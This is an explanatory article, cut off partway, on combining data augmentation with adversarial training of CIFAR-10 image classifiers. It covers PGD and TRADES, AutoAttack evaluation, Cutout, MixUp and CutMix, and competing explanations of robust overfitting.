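# Data augmentation in adversarial training: why it first failed and how weight averaging made it work

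## What do adversarial training and data augmentation do?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered its input to mislead it. Data augmentation, an older and simpler practice, stretches a limited set of training images by showing the network versions that have been shifted, mirrored, partly blanked out, or blended with one another. Both procedures train on changed images and aim for a classifier that can handle images it has never seen, so combining them seemed likely to help. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that two popular augmentations did no better than simply stopping adversarial training early. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got clear gains from the same augmentations by also keeping a running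 average of the network's weights during training and testing the network with those averaged weights.

### The attack and the training objective

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs, cars and boats. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the network receives 3,072 numbers per image.

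An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Formally, the change δ has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε = 8/255. The ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is its largest entry, ignoring sign, and dividing by 255 puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes within this limit shift each value by at most about 3% of the brightness range, which is hard to see, but they can make ordinary networks misclassify images.

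Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its standard form. They wrote training as a contest between an attacker who maximises the network's loss and a trainer who minimises it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *f* is the network with weights θ. The loss ℓ grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst change the attacker can make to the image, 𝔼 averages that loss over images, and the outer minimum selects the weights that make the average smallest. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

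Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbation step by step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, α is the step length, and clipping brings any value beyond the limit back to it. Suppose α is 2, the limit ε is 8, and a pixel value of 100 starts with a random change of +3. If the gradient stays positive, the change grows to +5, +7 and then +9, which clipping cuts to +8, so the pixel ends at 108.

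For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps from a random start. They then updated the weights as if the attacked image were an ordinary training image, and ran a new attack at every training step. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019).

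Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy on the test set was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classified correctly under attack, was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

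Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attacker sometimes assigned every image to the same class. Papers on adversarial training therefore tend to use large residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and is used for experiments that need little compute. The "wide" variant WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the standard width, and 36 million weights. Rebuffi and colleagues got their best results with WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights.

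They did not train these networks on the objective above but on a variant, TRADES, which comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues. Its starting point is a piece of bookkeeping. If an attacker can succeed on an image, then either the network already gets that image wrong, or it gets it right but the image lies within ε of the boundary where the network's decision changes. Robust error is therefore the sum of ordinary error and "boundary error", and the TRADES loss has a term for each:

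$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on the clean image. In the second, *D* measures how much the attack changes the prediction (in practice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions coincide), and β sets the weight of this penalty. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because with no perturbation the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero. Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang, Xing and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

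### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where that one failed. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses were all similar. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients would do much better.

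Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this was too hopeful. PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall, and running it longer then adds little. The cross-entropy loss causes a worse problem. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The network then looks robust when it is only hard to attack with this loss. One defence they examined kept 79.7% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 40.2% under their full set of attacks.

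The full AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first is an improved PGD that halves its step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point it has found. The second uses the same algorithm with a loss that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. This loss is minus the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 9, 6 and 3 and the image is correctly classified, the loss is −(9−6)/(9−3) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

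Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomised components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. Models with sound adversarial training had modest losses. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, the TRADES model from 56.4% to 53.1%, and the early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.4%. These changes reduced the lead of early stopping over TRADES from 1.6 points to 0.3. Gains from augmentation are mostly about one to three points, so a result that rests on short PGD attacks alone is somewhat suspect.

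AutoAttack soon became the standard test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Rebuffi and colleagues used a quick attack, 40 steps of PGD, for their training curves. They took their final figures from AA+MT, which combines AutoAttack's two PGD variants with another attack, MultiTargeted. On the three CIFAR-10 networks they tested with both, AA+MT and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.11 points. On CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, AutoAttack's figures were 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than AA+MT's.

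### The augmentations

The baseline is pad-and-crop. It adds a 4-pixel border to every side of the image, which makes it 40×40, and then cuts out a 32×32 window at random. The window can sit in 9 × 9 = 81 places, so recipes that also mirror images half the time get 162 versions of each photograph. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) reports that these variations cut the test error of a ResNet-18 from 10.6% to 4.7% in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues already used random crops and flips in adversarial training, so the later dispute was about adding stronger methods on top of them.

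DeVries and Taylor proposed Cutout, which blanks a square patch of the image. Hiding a dog's head, for example, is meant to make the network learn to recognise the dog from the rest of its body. A patch of length 14 covers 196 of the 1,024 pixels, or 19%, and the 16×16 patch they chose for CIFAR-10 covers a quarter. These are maximums, because Cutout picks the centre of the patch at random and lets the patch extend past the edge of the image. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good performance, and suggested that the network needs to train on some nearly whole images.

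MixUp, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

With λ = 0.7, mixing a dog image with a cat image gives a picture in which every pixel is 70% dog and 30% cat, and the network is trained to output a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The method draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. All proportions are equally likely when α = 1, but one of the two images usually dominates when α = 0.2, the default of Rebuffi and colleagues.

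In CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, a patch from a second image fills the hole that Cutout would leave blank:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask *M* is 1 where the first image stays and 0 inside the patch, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ is now the share of the area that the first image keeps. If a 16×16 patch of cat covers a quarter of a dog picture, the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. Every pixel still comes from a real photograph. Yun and colleagues claim this as an advantage over Cutout and MixUp, because Cutout wastes part of the image and MixUp produces unnatural overlays.

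The remaining two methods choose among many simple operations, such as rotating, shearing or changing the contrast. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) learns which ones to use. Its policy consists of many sub-policies, each a pair of operations with a probability and a strength, and every training image gets one sub-policy at random. Finding the policy takes a lot of compute, because a second network proposes candidates and learns by reinforcement from the accuracy they produce, which requires training thousands of models, as *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) describes. *RandAugment* (2019) matched or surpassed AutoAugment with a far smaller search. It has two settings, the number of operations to apply in a row and a single strength that they all share, and a grid search over these is enough, according to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based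 Image Classification* (2022).

These augmentation methods all work in ordinary training. AutoAugment reached a test error of 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 0.6 points better than the previous record. The original papers on the other three methods report the following results.

| Augmentation | Network | Test error without | Test error with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | ResNet-18 | 4.72% | 3.99% | DeVries and Taylor |
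| Cutout | WRN-28-10 | 3.87% | 3.08% | DeVries and Taylor |
| MixUp | PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% | Zhang, Cisse and colleagues |
| MixUp | WRN-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% | Zhang, Cisse and colleagues |
| CutMix | PyramidNet-200 | 3.85% | 2.88% | Yun and colleagues |

The methods remove between 15% and 29% of the mistakes that remain with pad-and-crop, and they add almost no computation. Yun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 the validation error of an ordinary network began to rise after the learning rate dropped, whereas with CutMix it kept falling. Adversarial training suffers from a much more severe form of this problem, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training. Because augmentation was already known to reduce overfitting, there was reason to expect it to help against attacks too.

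Zhang, Cisse and colleagues claimed that MixUp alone makes networks more robust, but their evidence is weak by later standards. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, MixUp lowered the error under a one-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but under a ten-step attack only from 99.9% to 99.6%. Augmentation can't replace adversarial training, and the serious proposal was always to use the two together.

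### Augment first, then attack

Used together, they make up a training step with three parts:

1. Augment a batch of images, turning each image *x* and label *y* into *x′* and *y′*.
2. Attack the augmented image *x′* with PGD, keeping the perturbation within ε of *x′*.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the result.

With TRADES, Rebuffi and colleagues put *x′* and *y′* in place of *x* and *y* in both terms of the loss. Attacking the original image first and augmenting it afterwards can weaken the attack, because PGD fits its perturbation to one particular image, adjusting all 3,072 numbers together. A 16×16 Cutout patch then erases up to a quarter of the perturbation. CutMix does the same and pastes in a piece of a perturbation that PGD had fitted to a different image. MixUp with λ = 0.7 shrinks a change of 8 brightness levels to 5.6, then adds up to 2.4 levels from the other image's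 perturbation, which may well point the wrong way. In each case, the network trains against a weaker attack than it will face in the test, where the perturbation is left intact. Mirroring, by contrast, flips the perturbation along with the image.

Rebuffi and colleagues report that augmenting first was significantly better in their experiments, and they give this same reason, but they provide no figures. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) provide some in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained a ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and applied each augmentation either before or after the attack. The robust accuracies below are against 20-step PGD.

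| Augmentation | Clean, augmenting after | Clean, augmenting before | Robust, augmenting after | Robust, augmenting before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 73.98% | 62.66% | 39.87% | 40.89% |
| Cutout | 69.72% | 70.10% | 27.61% | 36.49% |
| CutMix | 72.15% | 62.63% | 40.61% | 40.72% |

Without any of the three, the network reached 74.91% clean and 42.13% robust accuracy.

The order clearly matters for Cutout, where augmenting first adds almost nine points. The differences for MixUp (one point) and CutMix (0.11 points) may only be chance variation between training runs, since elsewhere in the same paper the plain network scores 42.89% and 43.12% with what appear to be the same settings. Under a second attack, CW-20, which uses a different loss, the advantage of augmenting first is larger, at 6.0 points for MixUp, 12.4 for Cutout and 4.2 for CutMix. All six comparisons favour augmenting first,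 which agrees with what Rebuffi and colleagues saw on much larger networks. However, clean accuracy drops by about ten points for MixUp and CutMix, perhaps because so small a network cannot handle mixed images and a full-strength attack at once.

Huang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and their two attacks give conflicting results on whether augmentation helps. Under PGD, every augmented network does worse than the plain one. Under CW-20, MixUp and CutMix beat it by 5.7 and 7.7 points when applied before the attack in training. AutoAttack uses the strongest attack's result, so by the same rule we could take the lower of the two figures for each network. The networks are then about equal, with plain training at 40.6%, MixUp at 40.9% and CutMix at 40.7%.

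## What is robust overfitting, and how is it explained?

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, a network's test accuracy tends to hold steady or rise slowly even after it classifies every training image correctly, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can and keep the last network. Rice and colleagues showed that robust overfitting makes this practice harmful in adversarial training.

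### The learning curve

Their main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2%, but it rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

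The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It also happened when they limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm (its overall length) instead of its ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Robust error under ℓ∞ attack, lowest → final | Robust error under ℓ2 attack, lowest → final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% → 45.6% | 25.2% → 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 28.4% → 31.1% |
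| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 56.8% → 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% → 85.5% | 63.0% → 94.8% |

Robust overfitting appears largest on ImageNet, but those figures are also the least certain. Rice and colleagues got them by continuing to train networks that others had published, and the final ℓ∞ error varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch.

Robust overfitting is different from "catastrophic overfitting", which occurs in networks trained against a one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that robust accuracy against a multi-step PGD attack can then fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Attacking the training images with a stronger method reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately, but it doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because the network does withstand attacks on those images.

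### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

A simple, long-known remedy is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network, after each epoch and keep the one with the lowest robust error. With this change alone, plain PGD training caught up with methods that had seemed to improve on it. Its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack.

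TRADES had already benefited from early stopping. Its public code trains for 76 epochs, one epoch past the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that drop was the best. On the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, the robust error of TRADES rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images slightly biases the evaluation, because those images then help select the network they are used to evaluate. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose a checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that most of the experiments below also use. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Early stopping therefore works without using the test set to choose the checkpoint,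 and any other remedy is only worth using if it does better.

### Smoother schedules and larger networks

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting starts when the learning rate drops, but Rice and colleagues found that lowering the rate more gradually did not prevent it. They tried several schedules, including a long series of small reductions, linear decay and cosine decay. The error curves became smoother but still turned upward, and none of these schedules matched the sudden drop's robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, overfitting started before any drop. A low learning rate seems to matter more than a sudden change, perhaps because smaller weight updates let a network fit individual training images more closely.

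Using a larger network doesn't remove the effect either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of the WRN-28-10, the lowest robust error improved from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but error still rose by seven points between the two. In ordinary training, test error often falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow, a pattern known as double descent, which researchers use to explain why huge networks generalise well. Rice and colleagues saw this pattern in robust error too, and concluded that it was separate from overfitting over time. Strong penalties on large weights did close the gap between the best and final checkpoints, but only by making the network worse throughout training. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra images from outside the training set clearly beat early stopping.

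There is still no agreed explanation for robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names sharp loss landscapes and memorisation as the key factors, while *Does Order Matter* (2026) also points to theories about training stability and about the complexity of what a robust network must represent.

### A sharpening loss landscape

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) studied how a network's loss under attack changes when its weights change. The "weight loss landscape" is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect this loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. They moved all the weights in a random direction, scaled to the size of each filter in the network, and recorded the loss at various distances, attacking the images afresh each time. Two earlier studies had instead reused image perturbations made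 for the unmoved network, which underestimates the loss, and had found no useful pattern.

With fresh attacks, a flatter loss landscape clearly went with a smaller difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. A PreAct ResNet-18 was most robust at epoch 103. Until then, the landscape stayed flat and the two accuracies were similar. Afterwards, the landscape became sharper and the accuracies diverged. At epoch 200, the network withstood attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalisation gap. The corresponding gap in ordinary training is under 10 points. A flatter landscape also went with a smaller gap in a comparison of five methods, which included plain adversarial training, early stopping and TRADES.

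So far this is only a correlation, and sharpness could be a by-product of fitting the training images closely. Wu and colleagues went further and forced the landscape to be flat. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, adds a second attacker who changes the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

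Here *v* is the change to the weights, *l* runs over the layers, and γ limits the change to a fraction of each layer's own size. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack every image in the batch with PGD, as usual.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole attacked batch.
3. Compute the gradient at these worsened weights, use it to update the network, and then take the worsening shift away again.

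The network therefore learns weights that still perform well when changed slightly. In the comparisons below, γ is at most 0.01, so the second attacker changes each layer's weights by at most 1% of their norm. The extra computation adds about 8% to training time.

On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint's robust accuracy against 20-step PGD improved from 52.79% to 55.39%. The last checkpoint improved from 44.44% to 54.73%, which reduced the gap between the best and last checkpoints from 8.35 percentage points to 0.66. Robust accuracy also improved under AutoAttack. On a WRN-34-10, it rose from 52.6% to 54.0% for plain adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES.

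The direction of the shift matters a great deal. Random shifts flattened the landscape only when they reached about 60% of the size of the weights, and shifts that large made the network hard to train. This weakens the theoretical argument that Wu and colleagues offer, which is a PAC-Bayes bound (a statistical limit on error for networks with randomly shifted weights). In the bound, the gap depends on how much random shifts raise the loss, yet training with random shifts hardly helped.

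Flatness isn't enough, either. The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape of all the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy, because it had reached only 60% on its training images. Setting γ to 0.02 gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap in that experiment, but lower robust accuracy on the test images. A small gap is of little use if the network has learned less. Weight perturbation also makes training images harder to fit, so its success is what we would expect if fitting them closely were the real cause of robust overfitting.

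### Memorising labels that don't fit

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the "one-hot" labels normally used in training, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some photographs are ambiguous, such as a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog, and an attack makes them more ambiguous. The network can match a one-hot label on such an image only by memorising it. In their account, the network first learns general patterns, and after the learning rate drops it bends its decision boundary to fit the remaining hard cases, which makes it less robust on other images.

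Networks can memorize training labels even in adversarial training. Dong, Xu and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy on those labels, even under attack. Plain PGD training failed on the same task. They attributed the failure to unstable gradients, since the network evidently had enough capacity to fit the labels.

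They support their explanation with two observations. Robust overfitting disappears when ε is small, as one would expect if small perturbations leave the labels accurate. Also, two networks trained from different random starting points largely agreed on which images were hard. The rank correlation (Kendall's coefficient) between their losses was 0.85, which means the two networks ranked about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. This suggests that difficulty depends mostly on the images themselves. Neither observation shows that memorising the hard images causes the decline.

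Their remedy, temporal ensembling, comes closer to doing so. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises predictions on the attacked version of the image that differ from that average. If the network has given an image a 60% chance of being a cat for many epochs, the penalty discourages a jump to 99%. With this penalty, the accuracy of a ResNet-18's final checkpoint rose from 44.92% to 54.83% against ten-step PGD, and from 41.84% to 49.62% against AutoAttack.

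Two rival methods that also soften the label of each image individually did equally well. Self-adaptive training ended training with 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of a "teacher" network, reached 49.83% when combined with weight averaging. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label by the same small amount, ended at only 44.39%. This gap is good evidence that softening helps most when it is applied to the right images.

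*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) proves a lower limit on the hidden label noise in adversarial training. This noise arises because perturbing an image changes the probabilities that an ideal classifier would assign to it, but training keeps the original label. Suppose an attack turns images that are certainly cats into images that are cats with probability 0.9. Labelling them all "cat" is then like having about 10% wrong labels. For moderate perturbations, the lower limit rises with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images.

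In their most telling experiment, the attack doesn't adapt to the network being trained. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an already robust network, and then ran ordinary training of a new network on the fixed results. The new network clearly overfitted at ε = 16/255. It didn't when random Gaussian noise replaced the attack, even at a radius of 80/255. Overfitting can thus arise without an adapting attack, provided that the perturbation changes what the image appears to show. However, the perturbation was twice the usual size, and the training set was a tenth of the usual size.

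Dong, Liu and Shang also dispute that double descent is separate from robust overfitting. They trained a WRN-28-5 at a constant learning rate for far longer than usual, and its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinarily trained networks show this second fall mainly when many of their training labels are wrong, so the result fits the label-noise explanation well.

Robust overfitting hardly reduces clean accuracy, and *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) offers a possible explanation. It studied models trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, on data with some deliberately wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack jumped sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly. Memorising a mislabelled image may cause errors only in a small region around that image. Few natural photographs fall into that region, but an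 attacker can search for it.

The newest version of the memorisation account comes from *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that networks got wrong most often during training (the hard images) and the 10,000 they got wrong least often (the easy images). When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and to fall rapidly on the test set, while the easy images showed no change. Removing hard images at that point improved test accuracy in ordinary training, and improved it more in adversarial training.

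A one-layer model shows why attacks widen the difference between hard and easy images. An image's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(*m*), where *m* is its distance from the decision boundary and σ is the logistic function. If an attack moves a hard image from distance 1 to 0 and an easy one from 5 to 4, the hard image's pull grows from 0.27 to 0.50, while the easy image's grows only from 0.007 to 0.018. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks, where larger values of ε raised errors a lot on hard images and very little on easy ones. They propose smoothing each label in proportion to the difficulty of its image, which keeps the hard images in use.

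### Hard images or easy ones?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, leaving out some images based on their loss. Removing images with a large loss just before overfitting would normally begin did not prevent it, but removing images with a small loss throughout training did. They interpret this to mean that as the network grows more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and training on those images is harmful.

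They therefore tried to keep every image's loss above 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct class. One version scales smaller losses up to 1.5. At the end of training, it reaches 56.9% robust accuracy against PGD, compared with 44.4% for the baseline, but only 26.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for the baseline. The other version applies adversarial weight perturbation only to images with a small loss, and it ends at 57.7% against PGD and 50.3% under AutoAttack. This second result is sound, but it is also consistent with the flat-landscape explanation.

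Timing may explain much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found that the harmful images were mainly ones whose loss had only recently become small, after the learning rate dropped. That is also when Lee and colleagues saw the network begin to fit the hard images. An image that was hard at epoch 99 and fitted by epoch 120 therefore counts as a hard image in Lee and colleagues' study and a small-loss image in Yu and colleagues'. The successful remedies all stop the network from making very confident predictions on its training images late in training.

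If memorised hard images cause the decline, removing them should prevent it, but the evidence conflicts. Yu and colleagues found that removing them didn't prevent the decline. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each chooses the images the other learns from, leaving out those with a large loss. Final robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% with co-teaching and 41.8% without it. The conflicting results may be due to timing, since co-teaching selects images throughout training, whereas Yu and colleagues removed them around one point in time. Nobody seems to have compared the two procedures under the same conditions.

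### Losing features that classes share

Another explanation is that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", and a car's one-hot label penalizes any probability given to "truck". Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that a network uses such shared features while its loss is high and later drops them to reduce the loss further, which leaves it relying on fewer features and easier to fool.

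To test this, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of the correct class, averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, and measured the similarity between each pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities indicates how much the network uses features shared between classes. In a PreAct ResNet-18, this sum rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8% and then fell to 42.5% at the same points. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of the ten classes, the similarity fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. At ε = 2/255, where there is little overfitting, the sum hardly changed between these two checkpoints.

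A small model with three classes shows why attacks would hit shared features first. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. All features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Training against an attacker then gives these weights:

$$w_{\text{own}} = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{shared}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

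The term 2ε appears because the attacker can lower a feature of the correct class by ε and raise a rival class's feature by the same amount. The extra term σ/√π appears because there are two rivals, and the attacker benefits from whichever has the stronger shared feature. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, an attack of ε = 0.2 leaves a weight of 0.60 on a class's own feature and 0.32 on shared features. At ε = 0.4, these weights fall to 0.20 and zero. Yet a second theorem shows that increasing the weight on shared features, up to the weight on a class's own feature, always makes the correct answer more likely under attack.

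The account can also explain why overfitting gets milder again when ε is very large, which is hard to explain with a simple label-noise theory. From the best to the last checkpoint, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at ε = 8/255 and by 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues found that networks trained at 16/255 never used shared features as much as those trained at 8/255 (the score peaked at 17.5), so their use of these features had less room to fall.

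The causal claim is the weakest part of this explanation. The three-class model describes where training ends up for a given ε, not a decline over time. Wei and colleagues also didn't restore shared features directly to see whether robustness returned. They found that distillation preserves both the shared features and the robustness, but distillation also softens the labels, which would reduce memorisation too. A falling similarity score could simply reflect growing confidence.

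### What the explanations imply for augmentation and averaging

All of these accounts can explain why overfitting vanishes at small ε, so that fact doesn't help to choose between them, although several of the papers cite it as support for their own account. Stronger augmentation and weight averaging provide a better test. Dong, Liu and Shang suggested that both probably reduce label noise, but the more specific predictions below are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

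| Explanation | Stronger augmentation | Averaging the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp landscape | Helps if it flattens the landscape without holding back learning too much | Helps, even with pad-and-crop alone, if the averaged weights lie in a flatter region |
| Memorised labels | Helps by making single images harder to memorise, and more so if it softens labels | Helps as long as the average includes weights from before the memorising |
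| Images with too small a loss | Helps if it keeps the loss on training images high | Leaves the cause in place, because the losses during training don't change |
| Lost shared features | Helps if mixed labels make shared features less costly to use | Helps as long as the average includes weights that still use those features |

The memorisation account gives less reason to expect augmentation to help than the table suggests. Cutout may hide the part of a picture that justified its label, and attacking what is left makes the label fit even worse. When Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on random labels, common regularisers, including data augmentation, made little difference to how well TRADES could memorise them. The shared-features account also gives less reason to expect MixUp and CutMix to help, because they choose the second image at random. A picture of a car is as likely to get a label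 that is part "frog" as one that is part "truck", even though a car looks more like a truck.

Two comparisons should best separate these explanations. The first is to use weight averaging with no augmentation stronger than pad-and-crop. If a sharp loss landscape causes robust overfitting, averaging could largely prevent the late decline in robust accuracy, but if the cause is training on images with too small a loss, averaging should at most delay it. The second is to compare Cutout with CutMix, which alter a patch of the same shape but treat the label differently. Under both explanations based on one-hot labels, CutMix should do better, but under the small-loss explanation, the better method is the one that keeps the training loss higher.

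## Why did stronger augmentation not help at first?

Four teams tested stronger augmentation in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in 2019 and 2020, before most of these explanations existed. All four concluded that it gave little or no benefit beyond early stopping. Most of their measurements hold up, but they cover fewer cases than that conclusion suggests.

### An early trial on a large network

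In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) mainly studied adding unlabelled images to the training set, but they also tested whether augmentation could bring a similar gain. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and added either Cutout or AutoAugment to the usual crops and flips. They used the settings from the papers that introduced these methods, and first checked that their code reproduced the published accuracies in ordinary training.

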